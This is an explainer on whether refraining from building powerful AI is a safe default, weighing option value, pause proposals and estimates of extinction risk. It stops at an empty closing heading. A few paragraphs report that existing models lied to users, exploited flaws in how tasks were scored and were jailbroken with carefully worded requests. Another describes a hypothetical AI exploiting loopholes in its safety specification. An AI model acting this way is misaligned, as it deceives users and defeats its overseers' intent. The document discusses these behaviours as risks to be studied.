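# Is Not Building Powerful AI a Safe Default?

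## What does it mean to call inaction a safe default?

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call it superintelligence, and some use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for much the same thing. It does not exist as of December 2026, and people who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether anyone should build it. One position is that not building it is a safe default, because without it the world carries on as before and people can take their time. Critics reply that the world without it is dangerous too, that people will die because of the delay, that one company's restraint does not stop the others, and that failing to decide also has consequences.

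*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) states the position briefly while discussing how to train AI systems on human judgments, and what a well-trained system should do when people disagree or the facts are unclear. A driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right at once. Irving and Askell thought that long-term decisions about AI are seldom like this, because it is usually possible to fall back on doing nothing yet, gathering more data and returning to human deliberation. They wrote that such inaction might not be optimal, but it is "hopefully safe", and it "matches the default scenario of not having any powerful AI system".

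Calling inaction a safe default makes two claims. The *safety claim* is that a world without powerful AI is safe. The *default claim* is that such a world is what people get if nobody decides anything. Either can be false while the other is true. If a world without powerful AI would be perfectly secure, but a dozen companies are racing to build powerful AI, then the default claim is false because doing nothing leads to powerful AI. The safety claim would be the false one if AI research stalled without anyone deciding to stop it, and an engineered pandemic killed most people thirty years later.

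"Safe" also has a strong reading, that a world without powerful AI holds little danger, and a weak one, that it holds less danger than building would bring. The weak reading could be true even if both options are very dangerous. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short essay that takes up a theme of the writer Lewis Anslow, calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and grants that standing still may sometimes be the smaller risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rough test of the weak reading. Delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. Irving and Askell did not make this comparison. Their sentence closes a passage subtitled "a hopeful note" and reads as an expression of hope.

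### Three meanings of "default"

"Default" can mean the status quo, a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes, or the fallback that applies when parties try to agree and fail.

The sentence "By default there is no powerful AI" can describe the status quo, forecast the future, or state the fallback if negotiations fail. As a description of the status quo in December 2026, it is true. As a forecast, it is doubtful at best, because people are working hard to build powerful AI. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reported that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of a coming "country of geniuses in a data center", which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says Amodei expects perhaps in late 2026, perhaps a few years later.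 As a statement about the fallback, whether the sentence is true depends on the rules already in place. If governments negotiate over a ban and the talks collapse, every developer stays free to build, unless the law already required joint permission, in which case powerful AI would stay unbuilt.

"Default" can refer to what will happen without intervention or to the status quo. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses it in both senses. The paper measures some delays from the date at which AI would launch "by default", meaning with no speeding-up and no pause, but it also uses "default condition" to mean life without superintelligence. Both uses are legitimate, but it is a mistake to establish a point about the status quo and then rely on it as a forecast.

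*Safe Stasis Fallacy* uses nuclear power as a precedent. It argues that opponents of nuclear power weren't campaigning for coal, but pressure for economic growth continued, so delaying reactors led to more coal rather than less electricity. The essay makes a similar point about AI. If all progress stopped today, people would keep finding new uses for existing systems, and disinformation and the automation of work would both continue. Even a completely successful halt would therefore rule out only one of the ways the present could change.

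### Kinds of inaction

Inaction here covers both not building powerful AI and not deploying it, which are quite different policies. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the years until someone has a deployable system and any further pause that developers choose once they have one. During that pause the system already exists, so researchers can study it, which is the appeal of pausing then, but a thief or a hostile government could also try to copy it.

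Some people would keep building powerful AI but restrict its use. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one such proposal, which they heard from senior figures in the industry. Companies would keep advancing AI but use it only for tasks that look harmless, such as persuading the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do this could perhaps persuade almost anyone of almost anything, so the harmless-looking task requires a dangerous capability. However little the AI was used, companies would still have built a powerful AI.

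The same gap appears in the sentence from Irving and Askell, where the party that holds back is sometimes the AI system itself. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) likewise lets an uncertain system fall back on a "null action", but only "in cases where this is safe". That condition matters because a system already running a power grid can do a great deal of harm by stopping. Whether a machine should hold still when it is unsure is a separate question from whether people should build it.

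Inaction can also vary in length. A delay means building powerful AI later than would have been possible, and a pause is a deliberate delay. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to cover a fall in general funding, a shift of effort away from riskier work, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Grace adds that such a halt might never end for inherently dangerous systems.

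Permanent relinquishment means never building powerful AI, but its advocates do not always start with that position. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, recommended a pause, arguing that there is "no hurry" to develop superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, later told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause is not enough and the ban must be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Different objections apply to these different positions. The objection that humanity would forgo the benefits forever is serious for Yampolskiy's ban but hardly applies to a five-year pause, unless people keep extending the pause until it amounts to a permanent ban without anyone having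 chosen one.

It also matters who is holding back. If a single developer stops, its rivals can continue. Bostrom describes a front-runner that uses its technological lead to pause for extra precautions, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. Bove reports remarks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell at a summit in New Delhi. Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. A government can restrain the developers within its reach, and for longer, but a world without powerful AI requires all of humanity to hold back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty with that aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.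 It would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. Inaction might therefore be safe for humanity as a whole without this being any guide to what a single company should do.

### Step risk and state risk

The danger of building powerful AI and the danger of living without it depend on time differently. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing the two kinds of risk. A state risk grows for as long as the world stays in a given condition. An asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, points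 out that the philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk.

Some arithmetic shows the difference. Call the yearly chance of death or extinction from causes other than powerful AI the *background hazard*, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard of extinction is a constant 0.1% a year. The chance of extinction within $t$ years is then

$$1 - 0.999^t,$$

which comes to about 1% after ten years and 9.5% after a hundred. Now suppose that building powerful AI carries a one-off 10% chance of extinction. That figure is 10% whether the step comes in 2030 or in 2130, unless people use the time in between to make the step safer. Waiting does nothing to a step risk by itself. All the benefit has to come from what people do, or learn, while they wait.

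The EA Forum entry also infers that most existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could have achieved, seems to lie in moving to new conditions rather than staying put. Human-made dangers account for most of this risk, and they tend to be step risks. This gives some support for inaction, though less than it first appears. Declining to build powerful AI prevents one step, but advances in biotechnology and other fields continue to bring new conditions. Some human-made dangers also last well beyond the step that created them. The risk of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as nuclear arsenals do.

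Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building even a "safer" superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with humanity, with a live round in almost every chamber. This comparison assumes that not building it is safe, because someone who declines to play roulette is out of danger.

Bostrom prefers to compare building powerful AI to surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly rises. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available. Refusing the operation is not safe either. Bostrom concludes that "the baseline is not safe" for humanity, since about 170,000 people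 die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

The surgery comparison also has problems. A patient consents to an operation. When Russell used the roulette comparison in 2026, Bove reports, he was complaining that governments let private companies play the game with everybody else's lives, and switching to surgery does not answer that complaint. Häggström thinks that building superintelligence should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. One can answer that a surgeon may work out the odds before asking the patient, and that the odds are the same whoever decides. That seems right, but the comparison still doesn't show whether anyone may go ahead.

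The other problem is that the comparison depends on who the patient is. It fits individuals well, because everyone now alive has a condition that will prove fatal. But new generations replace those who die, and nobody has shown that humanity as a whole has a fatal condition, so the comparison fits the species only if the background risk of extinction is high. How much weight it deserves therefore depends on how much future generations count relative to people now alive.

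### Existing people and possible people

A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts this view, and its calculations, under which high odds of disaster are often acceptable, depend on it. On this view, delay does serious harm because people who might have lived to benefit from powerful AI die in the meantime. Extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of future generations doesn't count. Häggström replies that existing people care about more than how long they live. Many care about future generations, and Häggström suspects that most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that carried even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. If so, a calculation that counts only the well-being of living people leaves out part of what those people want.

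An impersonal view counts all the lives an outcome contains, including those of people not yet born. Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to it through Ord, who argues that humanity's future could run to billions of years or more. A delay of a few decades is then a small loss compared with extinction, so what matters most is which course gives humanity the better chance of surviving. Waiting isn't necessarily that course, because a long wait exposes humanity to state risks. Bostrom planned to analyse timing from an impersonal view but set the work aside. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he concedes that it "might never get done" and warns that other important factors would bear on which timeline is best overall.

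### What would have to be true

Inaction is a safe default in the strong sense only if many conditions hold at once. The more modest claim that waiting is safer than building now requires only weaker versions of these conditions.

1. Building powerful AI soon is dangerous, and waiting either reduces the danger or keeps open a choice that building would close.
2. The world without powerful AI is not itself heading for catastrophe.
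3. The deaths and illness that powerful AI might have prevented are a price worth paying, or powerful AI would not have prevented them.
4. Waiting does not cost humanity its long-term future.
5. The delay is long enough to make the step safer and short enough that the accumulated costs do not outrun the gain.
6. If both courses carry grave risks, there is a moral reason to prefer the harm one fails to prevent over the harm one causes.
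7. Those who hold back either bring enough others with them or achieve something by holding back alone.
8. The pause can end, if it should, without a sudden and more dangerous burst of progress.
9. Going without a decision actually leads to a world without powerful AI, and not to one in which somebody builds it while everybody else is still deliberating.

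## What is the strongest case for waiting?

The strongest case for waiting is that if people build powerful AI too early and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake, whereas if they wait when they could safely have gone ahead, they can find this out and build it later. So as long as they don't know which mistake they are closer to making, they should lean towards waiting. This argument does not require a world without powerful AI to be safe.

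In this simple form, the argument counts against every irreversible step. It also leaves out the irreversible harms of waiting. Ending a ten-year pause does not bring back the people who died of cancer in its third year. Economists have worked on this sort of problem since the 1970s, and their version of the argument is more useful because it gives a way to work out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the harms.

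### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published analyses of irreversible choices. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of the model. The owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is permanent. The owner does not yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but will find out before the later decision.

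Let $B_2(1,\theta)$ be the later benefit of developed land and $B_2(0,\theta)$ that of preserved land, where $\theta$ stands for the facts that are still unknown, and let $E$ mean the average over all the possibilities. An owner who preserves the land for now can pick the better use once the facts are in. An analyst who forgets that the facts will arrive works out the average for each use and picks the larger. The *option value* of holding back is the difference between the two results:

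$$E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}] \;-\; \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines option value as the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Option value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the facts is on average at least as good as choosing before. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits to having left it out of calculations, as generations of other cost-benefit analysts have.

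Firms face the same problem. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, firms cannot recover most of the money they invest, but they can delay spending it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a theory on this in a 1994 book. In Fisher's summary, a firm is considering building a widget factory, and the price of widgets will soon either rise or fall and then stay there. By waiting, the firm loses some early sales but avoids building a factory it would regret. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already found that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of waiting, which can be large under ordinary assumptions.

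Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions are formally equivalent, though they measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning to someone who has already held back, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of being free to hold back, minus the costs of doing so. In both versions, postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

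A positive option value doesn't by itself show that waiting is better. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused the economist A. M. Freeman of confusing option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of holding back, which can be. They quoted Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting now, but one still has to weigh those benefits against the costs.

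In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that their subjects committed themselves less when they expected to know more later, as Henry's theory predicts. This doesn't show that the subjects chose well. The theory is also strongest when the choice is all or nothing. When people can commit a little or a lot, and benefits don't rise in proportion to the commitment, expecting to learn more does not always favour committing less. AI development comes in degrees, so the theory fits the decision to deploy a finished system better than the whole course of research.

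### A worked example

Suppose humanity could decide as one and had a powerful AI system ready to deploy. Success is worth 100, permanently going without powerful AI is worth 10, and catastrophe is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that deploying the system would cause a catastrophe. Waiting subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome and reveals whether the system is safe. These numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

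Deploying now is worth

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 80.$$

If people wait, they deploy the system when it turns out to be safe. When it turns out to be unsafe, suppose first that all they can do is shelve it for good. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10 - 5 = 77,$$

which is worse than deploying at once, even though the test is perfect and prevents every catastrophe. Now suppose that they can repair an unsafe system once they know about the fault, and that the repaired system is worth 90. Waiting is worth

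$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 90 - 5 = 93.$$

The test is equally informative in both cases, but people have different options after a bad result. In the terms of the previous section, the option value is 2 if they can only shelve the system and 18 if they can repair it, compared with a loss of 5 from waiting.

The chance of failure also matters, and informed people disagree widely about it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, one of the two people who called inaction "hopefully safe" in 2019, has since become much more pessimistic about building powerful AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. None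 of these is exactly the chance that one finished system is unsafe, but they give a sensible range to try.

| | 10% chance of failure | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 85 | 75 | 45 |
| Wait, shelve if unsafe | 86 | 77 | 50 |
| Wait, repair if unsafe | 94 | 93 | 90 |

If shelving is the only remedy, waiting is better than deploying only when the chance of failure is above 50%, so even Irving's figure makes the two options equally good. If repair is possible, waiting is better whenever that chance is above about 6%.

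The result for shelving depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to a future without powerful AI. At a 20% chance of failure, waiting to find out beats deploying whenever that future is worth more than 25, even if nothing can ever be repaired. Someone who thinks humanity could do half as well without powerful AI as with it should therefore wait, while someone who expects disease, ageing and eventual extinction without it should be much less willing to. Views about how good a future without powerful AI would be, rather than views about AI itself, may be the largest source of disagreement in this calculation.

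Real tests are also imperfect. Suppose a test misses some unsafe systems but never flags a safe one as unsafe. If unsafe systems can be repaired, the test only has to catch about 28% of them to justify waiting. With repair, the loss from waiting could also rise further, from 5 to nearly 18, before deploying became the better choice.

The option to build can disappear while people wait. They might die out from some other cause, or a temporary ban might harden into a permanent one. If $q$ is the chance of ending up without powerful AI for good, whatever the test would have revealed, then waiting with repair is worth

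$$98(1-q) + 10q - 5 = 93 - 88q,$$

and this stays above 80 until $q$ reaches about 15%. If losing the option means extinction, worth 0, the limit is about 13%. A competitor who deploys an unsafe system during the pause would cost humanity the option in the same way.

Information alone may therefore not justify waiting. The case for waiting also requires that people use the time to make powerful AI safer, that they can still build it later, and that little is lost by the delay. An advocate who argues only that AI is dangerous has not made most of this case.

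### Unequal stakes

Katja Grace, who argued in 2022 for taking a slowdown seriously, makes a shorter argument in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She complains that sophisticated people worry too much about over-regulating AI, when the stakes of doing so are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". On this view, even badly designed rules do little to weaken the argument, because their usual side effect is to slow things down by accident, which is also the lower-stakes mistake.

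On the example's numbers, Grace is right about a temporary mistake, since a needless wait loses 5 and a catastrophe loses 100. But a mistaken halt that lasts forever loses 90, nearly as much as the catastrophe. Over-regulation is therefore a "minuscule" problem only if the delay causes a fairly small loss and eventually ends. Grace thinks development would start again, but the blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects an attempted pause to become permanent, and regards never developing superintelligence as worse than running even a moderate existential risk. The two could therefore disagree about regulation even if they agreed completely about how bad extinction is.

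The chance of catastrophe matters as well as the stakes. If the chance were one in a thousand, avoiding catastrophe would be worth 0.1 on the example's scale, far less than the 5 lost by waiting. At 10%, it would be worth 10. Grace's argument relies on both very unequal stakes and a chance of disaster that is not tiny, and people who reject the argument often dispute the second part.

Bad regulation also probably doesn't always err in the less harmful direction. Critics of a pause worry that compliance paperwork could crowd out work on reducing risk, that research could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, and that governments might exempt national security projects. Such rules could slow careful developers without restraining dangerous ones. Grace's claim is more plausible for rules that bind everyone than for rules that bind only those already inclined to comply.

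### Ignorance about how to make it safe

The example simply assumed a chance of failure. One reason to think the real chance is high is that nobody has a method for making it low. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio treats it as indisputable that nobody knows how to make an AI at or above human level behave morally, or even as its developers intend. He observes that people who see no cause for worry offer various reasons for their confidence, but no technical method that demonstrably controls even existing general-purpose systems.

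Bengio describes one way this could go wrong. Developers give an AI a goal and a safety specification that says what it must not do. They can't write the specification completely, so they write an approximation in ordinary language. This causes no trouble if the AI can reach the goal without coming close to violating the specification under any reading. But if the two conflict, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find readings that fit the specification's wording but defeat its purpose. Companies use teams of lawyers to do the same with laws. Legislators then patch the law, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch a specification after a superintelligent system had found the loophole.

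Scher and colleagues support the point with evidence from existing models. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it made a particular choice. When Scher and colleagues wrote, people could still get past the leading models' safeguards fairly easily with carefully worded requests. Models also lied to users and exploited flaws in how their tasks were scored, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues consider these problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence, meaning getting it to pursue what people actually want. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

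In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people build superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, humanity will go extinct. In the example, this corresponds to a chance of failure near 100%, where deploying is worth close to nothing and even shelving the system for good is better. A reader who accepts the claim hardly needs option value to see that deploying the system would be a mistake.

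Most people are less certain than that, and for them, not knowing how to make a system safe is a weaker reason to wait, because it differs from knowing that the system is unsafe. Bengio answers that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. This seems a fair reply to complacency, but it is incomplete as an argument for delay, because a critic can ask for equally strong evidence that a long delay would not end in a different disaster. Bengio accepts that one has to weigh the pros and cons of each course, and thinks that caution comes out ahead because an unproven promise of longer lives doesn't justify a real risk that everyone dies.

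### What the time would be for

Bengio would accept finding "the cure for cancer a bit later" so that people have time to learn to control the risks. But delays have often brought no such gain in safety. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Nobody had chosen this delay, and it made penicillin no safer. Deliberate caution can also do harm. Grace cites the American ban on human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed half a million people a year worldwide.

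Advocates of a pause mostly want to use it for safety research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which an AI company stops making its models more capable and moves the staff who did that work to alignment and to its products, rather than dismissing them. At least part of the delay would then go to research, which answers the complaint that everyone would sit idle during a pause. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, treat alignment and slowing down as rivals for the same money and effort. In the worked example, though, each makes the other more valuable, because a wait without research is worth 75, and research that needs five more years is no use to people who have only two years.

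But some things may be impossible to learn without building. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent learning*, where knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from *dependent learning*, where only development produces it. An oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California. Someone can find out whether a forest plant has medical uses by studying the plant, and clearing the forest would not help. Where learning depends on development, the case for some development is stronger. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the reason to hold back can disappear entirely if only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

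AI safety seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can study existing models for years without making stronger ones, and there is plenty about those models that nobody understands. But critics of a pause point out that alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that the largely theoretical work of those years yielded little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of that work and now employs Scher and colleagues, has said that its efforts failed. If that experience is typical, a halt might leave researchers studying the same models until there is little left to learn from them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, which is less than some 2025 models used.

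Fisher and Hanemann partly answer this by asking how much development it takes to get the information. A few test wells may be enough, in which case there is no reason to drill the whole coast. The corresponding policy for AI would be to build slightly stronger systems, study them thoroughly and stop again. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, there is no safe way to test for those problems. Researchers would learn about them by building such systems, but too late to use what they learned, and they might not learn it by waiting either unless theory improves a great deal.

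This affects when to pause. Some people would wait until AI reaches roughly human level, because they think it will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and can help with safety research once it gets there. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, would rather pause as soon as possible, and argues that a later pause would be harder to bring about. One reason, from Scher and colleagues, is that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that specialised chips will have spread and that AI will be speeding up its own development, and both make a halt harder to monitor. The most productive time to pause may therefore come after people can no longer do it. How much this matters depends on how much more researchers could learn from a human-level system than from present ones, which nobody has measured.

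The record so far does not show that a pause would make powerful AI safe. The models that Scher and colleagues describe still had serious faults after years of alignment work. But those years were not a fair test of waiting, because capabilities were also advancing very rapidly. Nobody has tried several years of well-funded safety research on models that stay the same.

Waiting would also give people time to build better institutions. Bengio argues that even a perfect method of controlling superintelligence would not settle who controls it, and no institution yet exists that could stop a person, a company or a government from using it to dominate everyone else. Legislation, regulators and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to set up. Bengio adds that with perfect coordination, people would not strictly need to solve the control problem, because they could all decline to run dangerous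 experiments.

Grace points to a partial precedent in early recombinant DNA research, where scientists organised a moratorium on their own work, wrote guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, and then resumed. This shows that a pause can produce institutions, though it is much harder to establish whether the rules prevented any disasters. Building institutions has one clear advantage over alignment research as a use of time: negotiators and legislators can learn most of what they need without anyone training a stronger model.

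Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested using a long halt to make people more intelligent, by genetic or other means, so that enhanced researchers could solve problems that current ones cannot. Nobody has shown that this would work, and it conflicts with a form of restraint that advocates of slowing AI cite. Grace lists human cloning and the genetic modification of humans among the technologies that countries barely pursue although they could gain from them, and adds that stigma holds back research on intelligence. The plan would therefore require weakening the taboo on human enhancement while establishing one on building powerful AI. A child conceived at the start of the halt would need more than two decades to become a researcher, so genetic enhancement of embryos could help during a halt of several decades but not during a pause of five or ten years.

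## How dangerous is the world without powerful AI?

In the worked example, waiting stopped being worthwhile once the chance of humanity dying out in the meantime reached about 13%. Whether the real chance is close to that depends on the yearly risk of extinction without powerful AI, and so does the claim that not building it is a safe default. Waiting also has harms separate from extinction, because people would keep dying of age and disease, and humanity might survive but stagnate.

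### Natural risks

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's record of survival to estimate how high the natural risk of human extinction could be. There are no past human extinctions to count, and adding up the known dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, might leave out something important. The survival record reflects unknown dangers as well as known ones. The paper assumes a constant extinction rate $\mu$, which fits the fossil record for a wide range of species fairly well. The chance of surviving for $t$ years is then $e^{-\mu t}$.

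*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of lasting that long would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{14{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000} \approx e^{-14.3} \approx 0.0000006,$$

which is less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year it would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If one counts from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the two limits fall to 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000. All of these are ceilings, and the true rate could be much lower.

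The obvious objection is that if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation. People can only ever find that their ancestors survived, so finding this is perhaps no evidence of how likely survival was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors can still learn from *how long* they have survived. Suppose a species like ours typically dies out after 1,000 years, and science typically takes a million years to develop. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that develop science do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists look back on a much shorter history than human scientists do. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built this into their model, treating the step to science as a single chance event, the most cautious limit rose by only about a fifth, however improbable they made the event.

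This answer fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every species that develops science would then have a long history behind it, whatever its extinction risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it leaves no room for chance in the timing. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, a species has about a two in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the objection works only if an early start to science was even less likely than that. They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

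Other evidence fits the bound. Even the highest estimate for typical mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide arrive about once every six million years. One estimate puts large supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, but communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

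The low risk of extinction from natural causes therefore supports the safety claim. Even at 1 in 87,000 a year, that risk is about 0.1% per century.

### Human-made risks

The bound doesn't cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, and for those the record is short. As a rough illustration, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. They also cite a rough suggestion of a 1% chance that human activity eventually warms the planet by 20 degrees, which would make most of it uninhabitable. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and 1962 wasn't a typical year, but human-made risk exceeds natural risk even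 under assumptions that aren't very pessimistic.

It is still hard to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Most estimates of the risk of extinction are therefore far lower than estimates of the risk of disaster.

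The best-known figures are Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports them as 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Ord put engineered pandemics much higher, at about 1 in 30, and AI at 1 in 10, with a total of 1 in 6 for all causes. Removing AI from that total leaves about 7%, if the dangers are treated as independent. These are one philosopher's judgments, and most of that 7% comes from engineered pandemics and other future technologies.

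Researchers tried to get better forecasts by having forecasters debate each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events up to two years away. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers later brought the two types together. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in population below 5,000,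 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

| Cause | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 | Ord, next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | about 3% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | about 17% |

Ord's column is not quite comparable, because an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent collapse that leaves many people alive.

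The two groups mostly disagreed about whether a disaster would kill everyone. The experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear event that kills more than a tenth of humanity and the superforecasters gave 4%, but their estimates for extinction differed more than sevenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the difference came from disagreement about the severity of a nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would. Those who gave low figures pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote Pacific islands. Participants also disagreed about how often nuclear war had happened. They counted zero, one or two in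 77 years, depending on how they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade.

There are reasons to discount both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. Only 13 nuclear specialists gave a figure for nuclear extinction, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that only seven biorisk experts finished a follow-up survey. People are also very bad at expressing small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million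 when the organisers asked for odds and gave different examples. Experts are probably less suggestible, but nobody has shown by how much.

The superforecasters' better record does not, so far, settle the matter in their favour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had answers by 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, the experts 8.6%.

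### From a century to a year

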